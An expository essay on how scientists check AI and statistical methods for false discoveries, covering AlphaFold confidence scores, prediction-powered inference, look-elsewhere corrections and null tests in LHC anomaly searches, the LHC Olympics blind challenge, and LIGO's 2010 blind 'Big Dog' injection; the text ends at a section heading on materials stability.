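AlphaFold tends to give low confidence scores (pLDDT) to disordered regions, which don't settle into one shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low pLDDT predicted disorder about as well as the best specialised program. But a low score doesn't prove disorder, because some regions take a fixed shape only when they bind a partner, and others score low because AlphaFold had few related sequences to work from. AlphaFold 2 usually draws disordered regions as long, loose ribbons that are hard to mistake for real structure, while AlphaFold 3 sometimes draws compact, plausible shapes there instead. It generally marks these shapes as very low confidence, but they could mislead someone who ignores the colours that show confidence.

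High confidence is more misleading for proteins that switch between two folds. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 such proteins, with both shapes known from experiments. One method, AF-cluster, gives AlphaFold 2 small batches of related sequences to produce more varied models. About 30% of all its models matched neither known shape, but among its top-ranked models the share was nearly 70%, so choosing by confidence made the selection worse. Some of the unmatched models could in principle be real shapes that no experiment has detected, but Chakravarty and colleagues know of no evidence for this, and in one well-studied case the experimental evidence goes against it. They saw a similar pattern with AlphaFold 2's standard settings, so the small batches don't fully explain the result.

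These proteins are a small and unusual class, but the same weakness appears in other proteins. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is bound, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. A pLDDT score estimates how well a prediction agrees with an experimental structure, but if the protein has several, the score doesn't show which one.

*Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* reports that AlphaFold also failed to register highly destabilising mutations in a small protein called Gbeta1, in tests with as many as eight at once. A likely reason is that the confidence network was trained only on proteins stable enough for their structures to be determined. Predicted structures can still help with mutations if a different program uses them to estimate the effects. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* compared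 the estimates of three such programs with laboratory measurements of 117,135 mutations in 33 proteins. The programs did at least as well on AlphaFold 2's structures as on experimental ones, though less well where pLDDT was below 50.

### Correcting an average with a few measurements

Sometimes a scientist wants to know about a whole population rather than any one protein, for instance what share of 10,000 proteins have a long disordered region. If the scientist runs a model on all 10,000 and counts, and the model errs in one direction, the errors add up instead of cancelling. Lab Manager's *How to Use AI for Discovery*, a reprinted university press release, describes models that detect deforestation in satellite images. The models were accurate on individual patches of the Amazon but gave badly skewed results for the whole forest.

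Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small number of real measurements to estimate the model's average error, and then subtract it. Let f be the model's prediction and Y the true value, with N unmeasured cases and n measured ones. The estimate of the average is

(mean of f over the N unmeasured cases) − (mean of f − Y over the n measured cases)

and the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of it by

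1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Say the model finds disordered regions in 40% of the 10,000 proteins. The scientist measures another 200, chosen at random. The model flags 84 of these, with 18 false alarms and 4 misses, so 70 actually have disordered regions. The model's average error is 14/200, or 7 percentage points, which makes the corrected estimate 33%. The variance of the error, f − Y, is 22/200 − 0.07², or 0.105, and the variance of the prediction, f, is 0.24, so the interval is 33% plus or minus 4.6 points.

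| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 40% | 39.0 to 41.0% |
| 200 measurements alone | 35% | 28.4 to 41.6% |
| Both combined | 33% | 28.4 to 37.6% |

The interval from predictions alone is very narrow only because it ignores the model's bias. Without the model, the scientist would need more than 400 measurements to get an interval as narrow as the combined one. The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, because the measurements reveal the model's errors. A poor model helps less, and with the original formula it can even make the interval wider than the measurements alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving poor predictions less weight.

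A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the formula guarantees this only for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that one common version gave narrower intervals that missed the true value too often when it had fewer than 50 measured cases from an AlphaFold dataset. Scientists can also save effort by measuring the cases where the model is least certain, as *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) does, provided they know each case's chance of selection and correct for it. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tried such methods on 10,802 AlphaFold-based observations and found that, with few measurements, the intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should.

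The basic method also assumes that the measured cases are a random sample of the same population as the rest, and that the model was not trained on them. Proteins already in the Protein Data Bank violate both assumptions, because the archive contains only structures that laboratories could solve, and AlphaFold trained on many of them. If the model's average error were 2 points on those proteins and 7 on the others, the scientist would subtract too little and report 38% instead of 33%. Adding more proteins from the same archive would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

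## Null tests: how particle physicists control false alarms

Physicists looking for a new particle have no known answers to check calibration against, because nobody has seen the particle and it may not exist. But they can measure how often their method reports a particle when there isn't one. They do this with a null test, which means running the whole method on data they believe contain no new particle.

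*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes an early example. In the 1960s, physicists often found particles by looking for bumps in histograms. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred fakes generated from a smooth curve with no particle in it. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the fakes as significant and dismissed the rest of the histograms, including his own.

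### Bumps and sigmas

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together, and physicists call each recorded collision an event. Many events produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. From the two jets, physicists calculate the dijet mass, the mass a single particle would need to decay into them. Among ordinary events, called the background, the number of events falls smoothly as the dijet mass rises. If a new particle with a mass of 3 TeV (about 3,200 times the mass of a proton) sometimes decays into two jets, it adds a small bump near 3 TeV. A conventional search looks for one predicted particle, while an anomaly search looks for an excess over the background without specifying its cause.

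Event counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. If physicists expect 10,000 background events in some range of masses, the count will typically be off by about 100. A count of 10,300 is therefore three standard deviations, or "three sigma", above the expected number. If there is only background, the probability of a count at least that high is 0.00135. This is the p-value. It differs from the probability that the excess is a fluke, which also depends on how plausible the particle was to begin with, just as a method's positive predictive value depends on how many candidates are real.

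Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only at five sigma. Grosso and colleagues trace this convention to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year.

| Significance | p-value | Odds | Expected by chance among 100,000 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | 1 in 740 | 135 |
| 4 sigma | 0.000032 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
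| 5 sigma | 0.00000029 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

At that rate, chance alone would produce a few four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years.

### The look-elsewhere effect

A local p-value treats the location of an excess as if physicists had chosen it in advance. A global p-value is the probability of finding an excess at least that significant anywhere in the search. If the search covers N independent places, then

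global p = 1 − (1 − local p)^N

With 25 independent bins, the chance that at least one has a local p-value under 0.01 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1%, physicists would need a local p-value of about 0.0004, which raises the threshold from 2.3 sigma to about 3.4.

In real searches the places physicists look overlap, so they can't just count them. They can simulate many datasets containing only background, search each one, and count how often the largest excess is at least as large as the one in the real data. At five sigma this would take around ten million simulated datasets. In practice they often simulate about a hundred, count the smaller excesses, and extrapolate with a formula for how quickly larger ones become rarer. When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson, correcting for the search from 110 to 600 GeV multiplied the p-value by about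 100, which reduced the significance from 5.9 sigma to 5.1.

Physicists don't agree on how much should count as "elsewhere". A graduate student might correct for one histogram, but CDF, an experiment at an earlier collider, scanned 5,036 distributions in a single search, and a large laboratory may run hundreds of searches. A three-sigma excess that stands out in one histogram may be unremarkable across a whole experiment. Physicists usually correct only for the range covered by the analysis they are publishing, and rely on the strict five-sigma threshold to account for everything else. They still apply that threshold to the local significance, but Grosso and colleagues argue that they should apply it to the global significance because some searches examine far more possibilities than others.

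### Weakly supervised search

It is easy to train a classifier to recognise a particle whose decays physicists can simulate. In an anomaly search there is nothing to simulate, so nobody can label any event as "new particle". Weakly supervised methods use labels for whole groups of events instead. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, used such a method on four years of collisions:

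1. Choose a window of dijet mass 600 GeV wide, such as 2.9 to 3.5 TeV, and use the masses on either side as sidebands.
2. Use the sidebands to work out what background events inside the window should look like. ATLAS did this in two ways: a method called SALAD corrects simulated events, and one called CURTAINs transforms real sideband events.
3. Train a neural network to tell the real events in the window from this artificial background, using the mass of each jet and measures of whether it has two or three prongs.
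4. Keep the 10% of events with the highest scores, or the top 2%.
5. Fit a smooth curve to the surviving sideband events, extend it across the window, and check whether the window contains more events than the curve predicts.

The analysts then move the window by 300 GeV and repeat the whole procedure, including the training.

Suppose a fraction f of the events in the window come from a new particle, and events of a certain kind are r times as common among that particle's decays as in the background. Then events of that kind are

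f × r + (1 − f)

times as common in the window as in pure background. This number rises with r, so a classifier that learns to tell the two groups apart also learns to rank events by how much they resemble the new particle. If f is 1%, events with r = 50 are 1.49 times as common in the window, while events that the particle never produces are 0.99 times as common.

The selection can reveal an excess that was too small to see. A hundred events from a new particle on top of 10,000 background events are an excess of only one sigma. If the selection keeps half of the particle's events and 2% of the background, 50 events remain on top of 200, which is about 3.5 sigma.

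### How a bad score creates a bump

The classifier is meant to distinguish the new particle from the background. If the background inside the window differs in any way from the comparison sample, the classifier will learn that difference instead, usually more easily, because background events are far more numerous. The most dangerous case is an input that changes with the dijet mass, because the classifier can then identify events simply by their being in the window.

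Suppose the window and each sideband contain 10,000 background events and there is no new particle. An unbiased classifier would keep the same share of events in each region, but this one has partly learned to recognise the window, and keeps 12% of events there and 9% in the sidebands. The fitted curve predicts 900 events in the window and the analysts find 1,200, an excess of ten sigma. With a hundredth of the data, they would find 12 events instead of 9, an excess of only about one sigma. The false excess becomes more significant as data accumulate, just as a real particle's signal would.

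An earlier ATLAS search compared the window directly with its sidebands, so it had to use inputs nearly independent of the dijet mass. The corrections in SALAD and CURTAINs allowed the 2025 search to use more inputs. Methods that look for rare events have a related problem. They tend to give high anomaly scores to events with a high dijet mass because those events are rare anyway. One remedy is to set a separate score threshold at each mass, so that the selection keeps the same share of events at every mass.

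### Searching everywhere at once

Even with a perfect background sample, a flexible classifier can mistake chance clusters of events for a signal. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, measured how much this distorts p-values. They began with a simple search in which they drew 25,000 random points from a known distribution, divided the plane into 25 bins, picked the bin with the largest relative excess, and calculated a p-value for that bin alone. They repeated this many times with no signal present. Calibrated p-values would fall below 0.01 in 1% of runs. These did so far more often, because each run reported only the most extreme of 25 bins.

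A neural network has no bins, but each setting of its internal numbers selects a region of the data, and training picks a setting whose region has an excess. Hein and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks and decision trees, another common type of classifier.

| How the data are used | p-values when there is no signal | Sensitivity to a real signal |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on all the data | Badly wrong | Best, if the p-values can be corrected |
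| Train on half, test on the other half | Correct | Worst |
| Five-fold: train on four fifths, test on the rest, rotate | Sometimes too small | In between |

The five-fold method, a form of k-folding, can produce false alarms even though no classifier scores an event it trained on. When a large chance cluster is split five ways, part of it usually ends up in several folds. Classifiers trained on different folds then select the same region, and there is an excess there in each one's test events. The analysis adds up the five results as if they were independent, which they aren't. The problem got worse as the number of folds, k, rose from 2 to 10, probably because the training sets overlap more.

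For neural networks on the simple data, stopping the training early corrected the five-fold p-values. It didn't correct them for decision trees, which assign scores using averages over the training events and so fit chance clusters however early the training stops. Early stopping could also keep a network from learning a real signal. On simulated collisions from a contest called the LHC Olympics, the networks sometimes began to detect the signal only after about 40 passes through the data, but early stopping would usually have selected a version from the first ten.

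Hein and colleagues conclude that physicists may do best to accept slightly wrong p-values and correct them, because the fully safe option wastes data. That seems reasonable as long as the error is small and measurable. But when trained and tested on the same collisions, decision trees and networks without early stopping sometimes returned a p-value of exactly zero, which made correction impossible. Hein and colleagues also assumed that the background was perfectly known, which it never is at a real collider.

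### Three null tests

In a conventional search, the classifier is finished before anyone looks at the data, so physicists can measure its false alarms in advance. A weakly supervised classifier is trained on the events under study, so physicists have to test the whole procedure, including the training, on other datasets. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) describes three kinds of dataset for this.

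The first null test uses simulated collisions. The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, ran its anomaly detection methods on simulated background and found no false excesses. Physicists know exactly what such a sample contains, but simulations of jets are imperfect, so a method can pass on simulation and still fail because of some quirk of the real detector. SALAD is also harder to test this way because it builds its background from simulated events, which makes a test on more simulated events unrealistically easy. The CMS simulation was also equivalent to only about a fifth of the real data. A bias that produced an unremarkable two-sigma bump in that sample would produce one of about 4.5 sigma in the full data.

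The second is a control region, a set of real collisions that should contain almost no signal. The heavy particles that CMS and ATLAS were looking for tend to produce two jets with similar rapidity, a measure of direction relative to the beam. Both experiments therefore searched among pairs with similar rapidity and used pairs with very different rapidity as the control. The control events include all the detector's quirks, but they differ somewhat from the events in the search, so a bias can show up in one set and not the other. The control region could also contain a different kind of new particle. And there is only one such dataset, so it can't show how much the results vary by chance.

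ATLAS added a third test that uses artificial data. The analysts took a small random sample of the real events in the search region, trained a generative model on it, and used the model to produce full-sized datasets. Sampling weakens any signal. An excess of 300 signal events over 10,000 background events is three sigma, but a 1% sample has only about 3 signal events over 100, too few for the model to learn. To check this, the analysts added enough fake signal to produce a three-sigma excess, and the excess disappeared from the generated data. The test's main weakness is that generated data tend to be smoother than real data. CURTAINs also uses a generative model, which may imitate another model's output more easily than real collisions.

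ATLAS accepted a mass window only if, on every kind of test data, the typical significance and its spread were both below one sigma. The lowest of eight windows failed, so the analysts dropped it. According to Amram and colleagues, the artificial data revealed a large bias in that window that the other tests hadn't fully shown. ATLAS also used the artificial data to correct the results in the remaining windows. These corrections were at most half a sigma and only made excesses smaller, which protects against false alarms but could hide part of a real signal.

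None of these tests can confirm a five-sigma p-value directly. ATLAS used ten artificial datasets, enough to show a bias of half a sigma but too few to measure the rate of a false alarm that should happen once in 3.5 million tries. Measuring that would take millions of datasets, with new classifiers trained on each, so it matters a great deal where physicists confirm any new particle.

### Fixing the analysis first

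Physicists usually settle the inputs, windows, thresholds and fitting rules before they look at the region where a signal could be. If they looked first, they could keep adjusting the selection until a small bump grew, and each adjustment would add another chance of a false alarm that no formula accounts for. Rosenfeld warned in 1968 that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" to turn a two- or three-sigma fluctuation into a four- or five-sigma one.

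A decision is also easier to trust if analysts make it before seeing the results. ATLAS dropped its lowest window because of how the method behaved on test data. If the analysts had dropped it after seeing an awkward result there, readers would have had good reason to doubt the remaining results. In a weakly supervised search, though, analysts can fix only the procedure in advance. The classifier depends on the data, so the null tests have to repeat the training.

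### What the searches found

Neither search found a significant excess. CMS looked for particles between 1.8 and 6 TeV with five methods, one of them in two versions. The largest local excess was 2.9 sigma (a p-value of about 0.0019), at 2.3 TeV, and three other methods or versions had excesses between 2.2 and 2.6 sigma. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests gives an upper limit on the global p-value, even if the tests overlap. With up to 43 masses and six sets of results, that limit is just under 50%. The true value is lower because neighbouring masses share events, but the excess isn't strong evidence.

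Two of the CMS results peaked at 2.3 TeV. Their agreement is only weak confirmation because they came from two versions of the same method, which differed only in whether they used information about bottom quarks. Two of the other methods produced nothing above 1.5 sigma at any mass. The ATLAS search can't be used to check this peak because its results start at 2.6 TeV.

The largest excess in the ATLAS search was only 1.26 sigma. A shortage of events in the lowest remaining window was more surprising, with one result 2.98 sigma below the prediction. ATLAS reported 84 results, from seven windows, three sets of inputs, two thresholds and two background methods, so the chance of a shortage that large somewhere is at most about 12%. The shortage could easily be a fluctuation, but it didn't appear in the test data, and it could also mean that the background prediction was too high. In that case,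 the analysis might miss a small signal there, and its limits on new particles would be too strict.

If an anomaly search found a large excess, physicists would still need new data to confirm it. They could examine the unusual events, work out what kind of particle might have produced them, and design a targeted search. Running that search on the same data would give a meaningless p-value, because the excess in those data prompted the search. Amram and colleagues suggest setting aside 20 to 50% of the data in advance if no more will be collected. CMS and ATLAS have less need to do this, because both anomaly searches used collisions recorded by the end of 2018 and the experiments have collected more since.

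*Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the experiments had found no clear sign of new physics by the summer of 2026. CMS has put two anomaly detectors into the electronics that select which collisions to keep as they happen. The detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024. A selected event isn't evidence of anything by itself, but without the detectors some unusual events would be discarded before anyone could study them.

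### What a null result rules out

A search that finds nothing usually limits how common a particular particle could be. An anomaly search gives no single limit for "anything new" because its sensitivity varies widely between particles. CMS worked out limits for particular particles by adding simulated examples to the data and repeating the search. For a 3 TeV particle that decays into two jets with six prongs each, the best anomaly method could rule out signals about seven times smaller than an ordinary bump hunt could. For a particle that produces one unusual jet and one ordinary jet, the smallest signal the best anomaly method could rule out was two to three times larger than the smallest the bump hunt could.

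Weakly supervised methods also have trouble with very rare particles. With too few signal events to learn from, the classifier learns random differences instead and may discard most of the signal. So the null results are evidence against fairly common particles that make two unusual jets and a narrow bump in the mass range searched. They provide little evidence about rarer particles, and even less about particles that decay in other ways.

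Better classifiers can narrow these gaps but can't close them all. Amram and colleagues cite a theorem, proved by the statistician Arnold Janssen in 2000, that every test is almost useless at detecting some effects. Roughly, this is because an effect has to be stronger to stand out when a test allows for more kinds of effect. To keep false alarms at 1%, a search of one bin needs an excess of 2.3 sigma, while a search of 25 independent bins needs about 3.4 and a search of a million needs about 5.6.

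Physicists therefore have to choose which effects they least want to miss, even in a search meant to assume as little as possible. This choice can be hard to see. For example, an autoencoder, a type of neural network, gives jets from top quarks high anomaly scores when it is trained on ordinary jets. When it is trained on top-quark jets instead, it is poor at flagging ordinary jets as unusual, because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. Partly for this reason, CMS used several methods that miss different effects, although this also gave it more places to look.

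## Planted signals and rediscovery: testing whether a method can find anything

A program that never reported a discovery would pass every null test. Scientists therefore also measure a method's power, the probability that it reports an effect of a given kind and size when the effect is there. If they have no confirmed discoveries to test the method on, they can add a known effect to the data and see whether the method finds it, which physicists call signal injection. Or they can withhold a known fact and see whether the method rediscovers it.

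Scientists can plant signals openly or blindly. If the analysts know what was planted, they can repeat the test many times and measure how the method's power changes with the size of the signal, but this tests only the software. In a blind test, someone else decides whether to plant a signal, and the analysts must say what they believe before they learn the answer. This also tests their judgement, but it takes far more work, so they can't do it often.

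### Open planting at CMS

*Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2026) describes how the CMS Collaboration tested the five methods from its anomaly search. To measure the power of the weakly supervised methods, the analysts mixed simulated particles into real collisions and retrained the methods each time, as in the null tests. Power grew with the amount planted. It also depended on which simulated events they happened to plant, so they averaged five runs.

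They then compared the methods on fully simulated data, planting about as much signal as an ordinary bump hunt could just rule out. Each method kept the 1% of background events that looked most anomalous to it. For a particle that decays into two jets with two prongs each, the methods called CATHODE and QUAK kept half of the planted events. Selection multiplies the significance of an excess by roughly

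share of signal kept / √(share of background kept)

which here is 0.5 / √0.01, or 5, so a one-sigma excess would become five sigma. A method based on an autoencoder kept only 12% of the planted events, for a factor of 1.2, and one called CWoLa Hunting was not sensitive to this particle at all. But when the analysts planted a particle that produces three-pronged jets, all the methods did about equally well, keeping 20 to 40% of its events. Anyone who had tested CWoLa Hunting only on two-pronged jets would have thrown away a useful method.

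### The LHC Olympics 2020

The largest blind test of such methods was a contest on simulated collisions. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman, Shih and colleagues, 2021) reports that well over a hundred researchers took part and more than a dozen teams submitted results. The organisers first released a practice dataset with every event labelled, then three "black boxes" of a million unlabelled events each. On the LHC Olympics 2020 website, they asked teams for a p-value, a description of any new particle and the number of events it had produced.

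| Dataset | Planted particle | Planted events | Blind results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.5 TeV, decaying to particles of 500 and 100 GeV | 100,000, added to a million background events | Not applicable |
| Box 1 | 3.823 TeV, decaying to particles of 732 and 378 GeV | 834 | 4 of 9 submissions near the right mass |
| Box 2 | None | 0 | 4 of 5 listed results reported a particle |
| Box 3 | 4.2 TeV, decaying in two different ways | 1,200 and 2,000 | Nobody found it |

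The organisers made Box 1's signal too small to stand out in a plain histogram of dijet mass. They also changed the simulator's settings between datasets and used a different simulator for Box 2, so that a method that had only memorised the practice background would perform poorly.

Four correct masses out of nine overstates how well the teams did on Box 1. Three of the four were only within 200 GeV of the truth, and a team guessing at random between 2.5 and 5 TeV would get that close about one time in six. One of the three used a network trained on the labelled practice signal, and its author, Zhongtian Dong, later wrote that it might not have captured any real signal. The fourth team was right within its own stated error but also reported a particle in the empty box. That leaves two convincing submissions, one from particle physicists at Johns Hopkins University and the other from cosmologists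 at Berkeley. CERN's *Machine learning ushers in a new paradigm for particle searches* singles out the same two.

One team that got Box 1 wrong had trained its classifier on the practice signal. It reported a 3.5 TeV particle decaying to particles of 500 and 100 GeV, exactly the practice masses. Another team searched by hand and found a real bump, but it came from one of the organisers' simulator settings, not the planted particle.

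### A particle in 0.08% of events

Stein, Seljak and Dai (2020), in *Unsupervised in-distribution anomaly detection of new physics through conditional density estimation*, describe the Berkeley submission. They looked for events that were unusually common at one dijet mass compared with neighbouring masses. If x stands for the properties of the two jets and M for the dijet mass, each event's score is

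α = p(x | M) / p(x | M ± Δ)

The numerator is how common such jets are at that mass, and the denominator is an estimate of this from slightly higher and lower masses. Ordinary background changes smoothly with mass, so its scores stay close to 1. In Box 1, the scores rose sharply near 3,750 GeV. The highest-scoring events there also had similar jet masses, as they would if they came from decays of a single kind of particle. Random noise would have produced more scattered masses.

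| | Blind estimate | Truth | Error ÷ stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the new particle (GeV) | 3,772.9 ± 8.3 | 3,823 | 6.0 |
| Mass of the heavier product (GeV) | 727.8 ± 3.8 | 732 | 1.1 |
| Mass of the lighter product (GeV) | 374.8 ± 3.5 | 378 | 0.9 |
| Number of events | 1,000 ± 200 | 834 | 0.8 |

Finding a particle present in 0.08% of the events was impressive. The estimate of the main mass was off by only 1.3%, but that error was six times the stated uncertainty, which was therefore much too small. Stein and colleagues had also tried several combinations of jets and measurements and kept the one with the most significant anomaly. In a real search, that choice would have made the p-value hard to interpret, but here the sealed answer confirmed that the particle was there.

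### False claims in the other two boxes

Box 2 contained no signal, but teams reported particles at 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 TeV. One team correctly reported no resonance. The false claims were all at high masses, where there are few events and chance clusters are easy to mistake for a signal. The claimed masses also differed, which might have warned a careful reader. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) describes the contest as showing that unsupervised methods provide "a reliable model-independent first pass over collider data", but the Box 2 results are hard to reconcile with that description. However, contestants lost little by making a false claim, and physicists running an actual experiment would have demanded much stronger evidence before announcing anything.

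Box 3 contained almost four times as many signal events as Box 1, but no team found the particle. Four teams reported something else, such as a particle at 3.1 TeV or one between 5.4 and 6.4 TeV, and a fifth reported no signal. The organisers had split the planted events between two kinds of decay so that neither would give a significant excess alone. Some of the decays also produced ordinary-looking gluon jets, which left the methods fewer distinguishing features to use. Kasieczka and colleagues suspect that some methods were too finely tuned to the practice signal, which decayed like the one in Box 1 but not like the one in Box 3.

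After the organisers revealed the answers, several more methods found a particle in Box 1 at roughly the right mass, and one team withdrew its claim about Box 2. These results weren't blind, so they are much weaker evidence.

### Rediscovering the top quark

Because simulations are imperfect, CMS also tried to find a known particle in real data. No known particle fits its original search, which looks for a heavy particle that decays into two unusual jets. The closest candidate was the top quark. Top quarks are usually produced in pairs, and a fast-moving one can decay into a single wide jet with a mass of about 175 GeV. But the pair doesn't come from one heavy parent, so there is no bump in the dijet mass. The analysts had to look for a bump in the mass of a single jet instead, and they changed the training to match:

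1. Label the two jets in each event "jet 1" and "jet 2" at random.
2. Choose a range of masses for jet 1, such as 105 to 220 GeV.
3. Using half the data, train a classifier to tell the jets 2 whose partner falls in that range from those whose partner doesn't.
4. In the other half, keep the 0.1% of events whose jet 2 scores highest, and look for a bump in the mass of jet 1.

In background events, the properties of the two jets are generally unrelated, so the classifier has little to learn from them. In a top-quark pair, if jet 1 has the right mass, jet 2 is usually a top quark too. The group with jet 1 in the range therefore contains extra top quarks, and the classifier can learn what they look like without labelled examples.

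At the start, about 1% of the events in that range contained top quarks. The method failed with a range of 65 to 150 GeV, which is poorly aligned with the top quark's mass, but it worked with ranges of 105 to 220 and 145 to 250 GeV, where a rough estimate put the significance above ten sigma. On simulated events, the best of these classifiers improved significance by only about 15% less than one trained on labelled top quarks. The analysts could also work out what they had found, because the selected jets had three prongs, signs of a bottom quark and a typical mass of about 190 GeV before any calibration, all of which fit the top quark.

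This is good evidence that weakly supervised training works on real collisions. CMS calls it a validation of resonant anomaly detection in collider data, which seems a little generous given how much of the search had to change. The test used one training scheme, adapted from one of the five methods, and didn't check the step in which the original search looks for a bump in the dijet mass. The analysts didn't tell the classifier what a top quark looks like, but they chose measurements they knew would separate top quarks from background and used a simulated top-quark shape in the final fit. They couldn't have done either in a search for an unknown particle.

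### The Big Dog

In 2010 physicists ran a blind test on an entire scientific collaboration. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that Einstein predicted in 1916, and nobody had yet detected them directly. Physicists were looking for them with two LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy, which measured minute changes in the distance between mirrors. The collaborations agreed that a small team could secretly nudge the mirrors to imitate a wave several times, once, or not at all.

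Two LIGO physicists, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, tell the story in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. About five people knew the secret, and much of the top management did not. The team's actions left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to open.

On 16 September 2010, the software picked out a strong signal that rose in pitch, as the signal from two merging black holes or neutron stars should. Nine people discussed it on a call for half an hour, then alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the apparent source in the constellation Canis Major. The signal was nicknamed "Big Dog" after the constellation. For the next six months the collaborations checked the equipment, estimated the masses of the two objects and drafted a discovery paper. According to LIGO's own account, they calculated that noise would produce such an event only about once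 in 7,000 years. Hundreds of colleagues argued over the wording of the paper. Some wanted to claim a detection, others only "evidence", and a few wanted to wait for another event.

On 14 March 2011, about 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another hundred online met for a vote that unanimously approved work on a signal they did not know was fake. A separate committee had already reviewed the work. After the vote, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, Jay Marx, opened an envelope and told them. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reported no gravitational waves in the data after the fake signal was removed.

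The collaborations had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the envelope showed that the team that planted the signal had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. That team had mistakenly used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error at one detector. When the analysts allowed for both faults, they recovered the intended values. If they hadn't traced the faults, they might have changed analysis software that was working properly.

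One success doesn't show how powerful a search is, since a search that detects only one in five such signals still has a 20% chance of finding the one that was planted. LIGO and Virgo measured power with large numbers of open injections. The blind injection was more useful for testing people. According to Kanner and Weinstein, some colleagues tended to look only for reasons to dismiss an event, and others only for reasons to believe it. Not knowing whether the signal was planted made the believers more careful and gave the doubters a reason to keep working. The collaborations also had to agree for the first time on how much evidence was enough.

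When the upgraded detectors recorded the first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the physicists reused the 2010 checklist and adapted the review committee. Kanner and Weinstein remember the first days as surprisingly calm. But because of the drill, many people first asked whether this signal was a fake too. Even after the injection team said it had planted nothing, colleagues searched dozens of data channels and considered whether a disgruntled former employee could have done it. If the wave had arrived a few days later, after the official run had begun, the injection team might have been sworn to secrecy.

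### From planted effects to real ones

A method will find real effects at the same rate as planted ones only if the two are alike. Suppose a method catches 90% of particles that make two-pronged jets and 10% of all others. If nine in ten planted particles make two-pronged jets, the method will find 82% of the planted particles, but if only two in ten real particles make them, it will find 26% of the real ones.

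This matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose physicists think there is a 50% chance that a new particle exists in the range they search. An empty search should lower that chance to about 15% if the search's power is 82%, but only to about 43% if its power is 26%. Nobody knows what mixture of particles nature contains, which is a good reason to set separate limits for particular particles, as CMS did.

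People imagine both the planted signals and the methods that look for them. QUAK is an extreme case because it learns from a set of simulated particles to recognise roughly similar ones, and the CMS analysts tested it on particles from the same set. Its good scores show that it can find the kinds of particle it was given, but not that it can find something nobody has thought of. Box 3 was a fairer test of that because its signal differed from the practice one, though physicists had imagined that particle too.

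People also fail to imagine everything that could go wrong with the data. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, describes a 2003 search in which the analysts fixed all their rules in advance and found one candidate event. It was the noise of a propeller plane flying low over one of the sites. The analysts had no rule for excluding planes because private planes weren't allowed there, but the pilot was lost. Planting any number of fake waves wouldn't have revealed this problem.

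Blinding can also fail. According to a later LIGO document, blind injections are blind only by convention, since any member willing to break the rules could look up the record. Even honest analysts may work less hard if they suspect a signal is fake, or may recognise a fake because it looks too much like a textbook example. Planting signals rarely, and possibly not at all, makes guessing harder but also means fewer tests.

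Rediscovery avoids some of these problems because the effect is real, but leakage is a serious risk when the answer is already public. Even the choice of inputs can give some of it away, as with the top quark. Programs that recover famous formulas may have the same problem, which is one reason some researchers test AI agents in invented worlds whose laws appear in no textbook. Known facts are also an unusually easy test, because scientists tend to find the strongest and simplest effects first. A method that can't recover them is probably not ready to search for new ones, but success doesn't show that it can find what earlier scientists missed.

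## Held-out experiments: making and identifying predicted materials

A planted signal tests a method on an effect chosen in advance. To find out whether a particular prediction is true, scientists usually need a held-out experiment, a new measurement made after the prediction to test it. CASP uses protein structures that laboratories were solving anyway, but nobody would have done these experiments without the prediction. The result can't leak into the model because it doesn't exist when the model makes the prediction. However, the experimenters know what they hope to find, and they have to interpret what they measure. Most disputes about machine-predicted materials have been about that interpretation.

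When someone says "we discovered a material", they are making up to five claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It is stable in calculation | Its calculated energy, compared with that of every competing compound |
| It was made | Measurements that leftover ingredients and known by-products can't explain |
| It has the predicted structure | A measurement that distinguishes the predicted arrangement of atoms from similar ones |
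| It is new to science | A search of databases and old papers, including for slightly different versions |
| It is useful | A measured property, compared with the best material already known |

A laboratory can make a substance with the right ingredients but the wrong structure, or make exactly what the model predicted and then find that it was reported decades ago. Failed attempts are weaker evidence than successful ones, because a different recipe might have worked.

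### Stability in calculation

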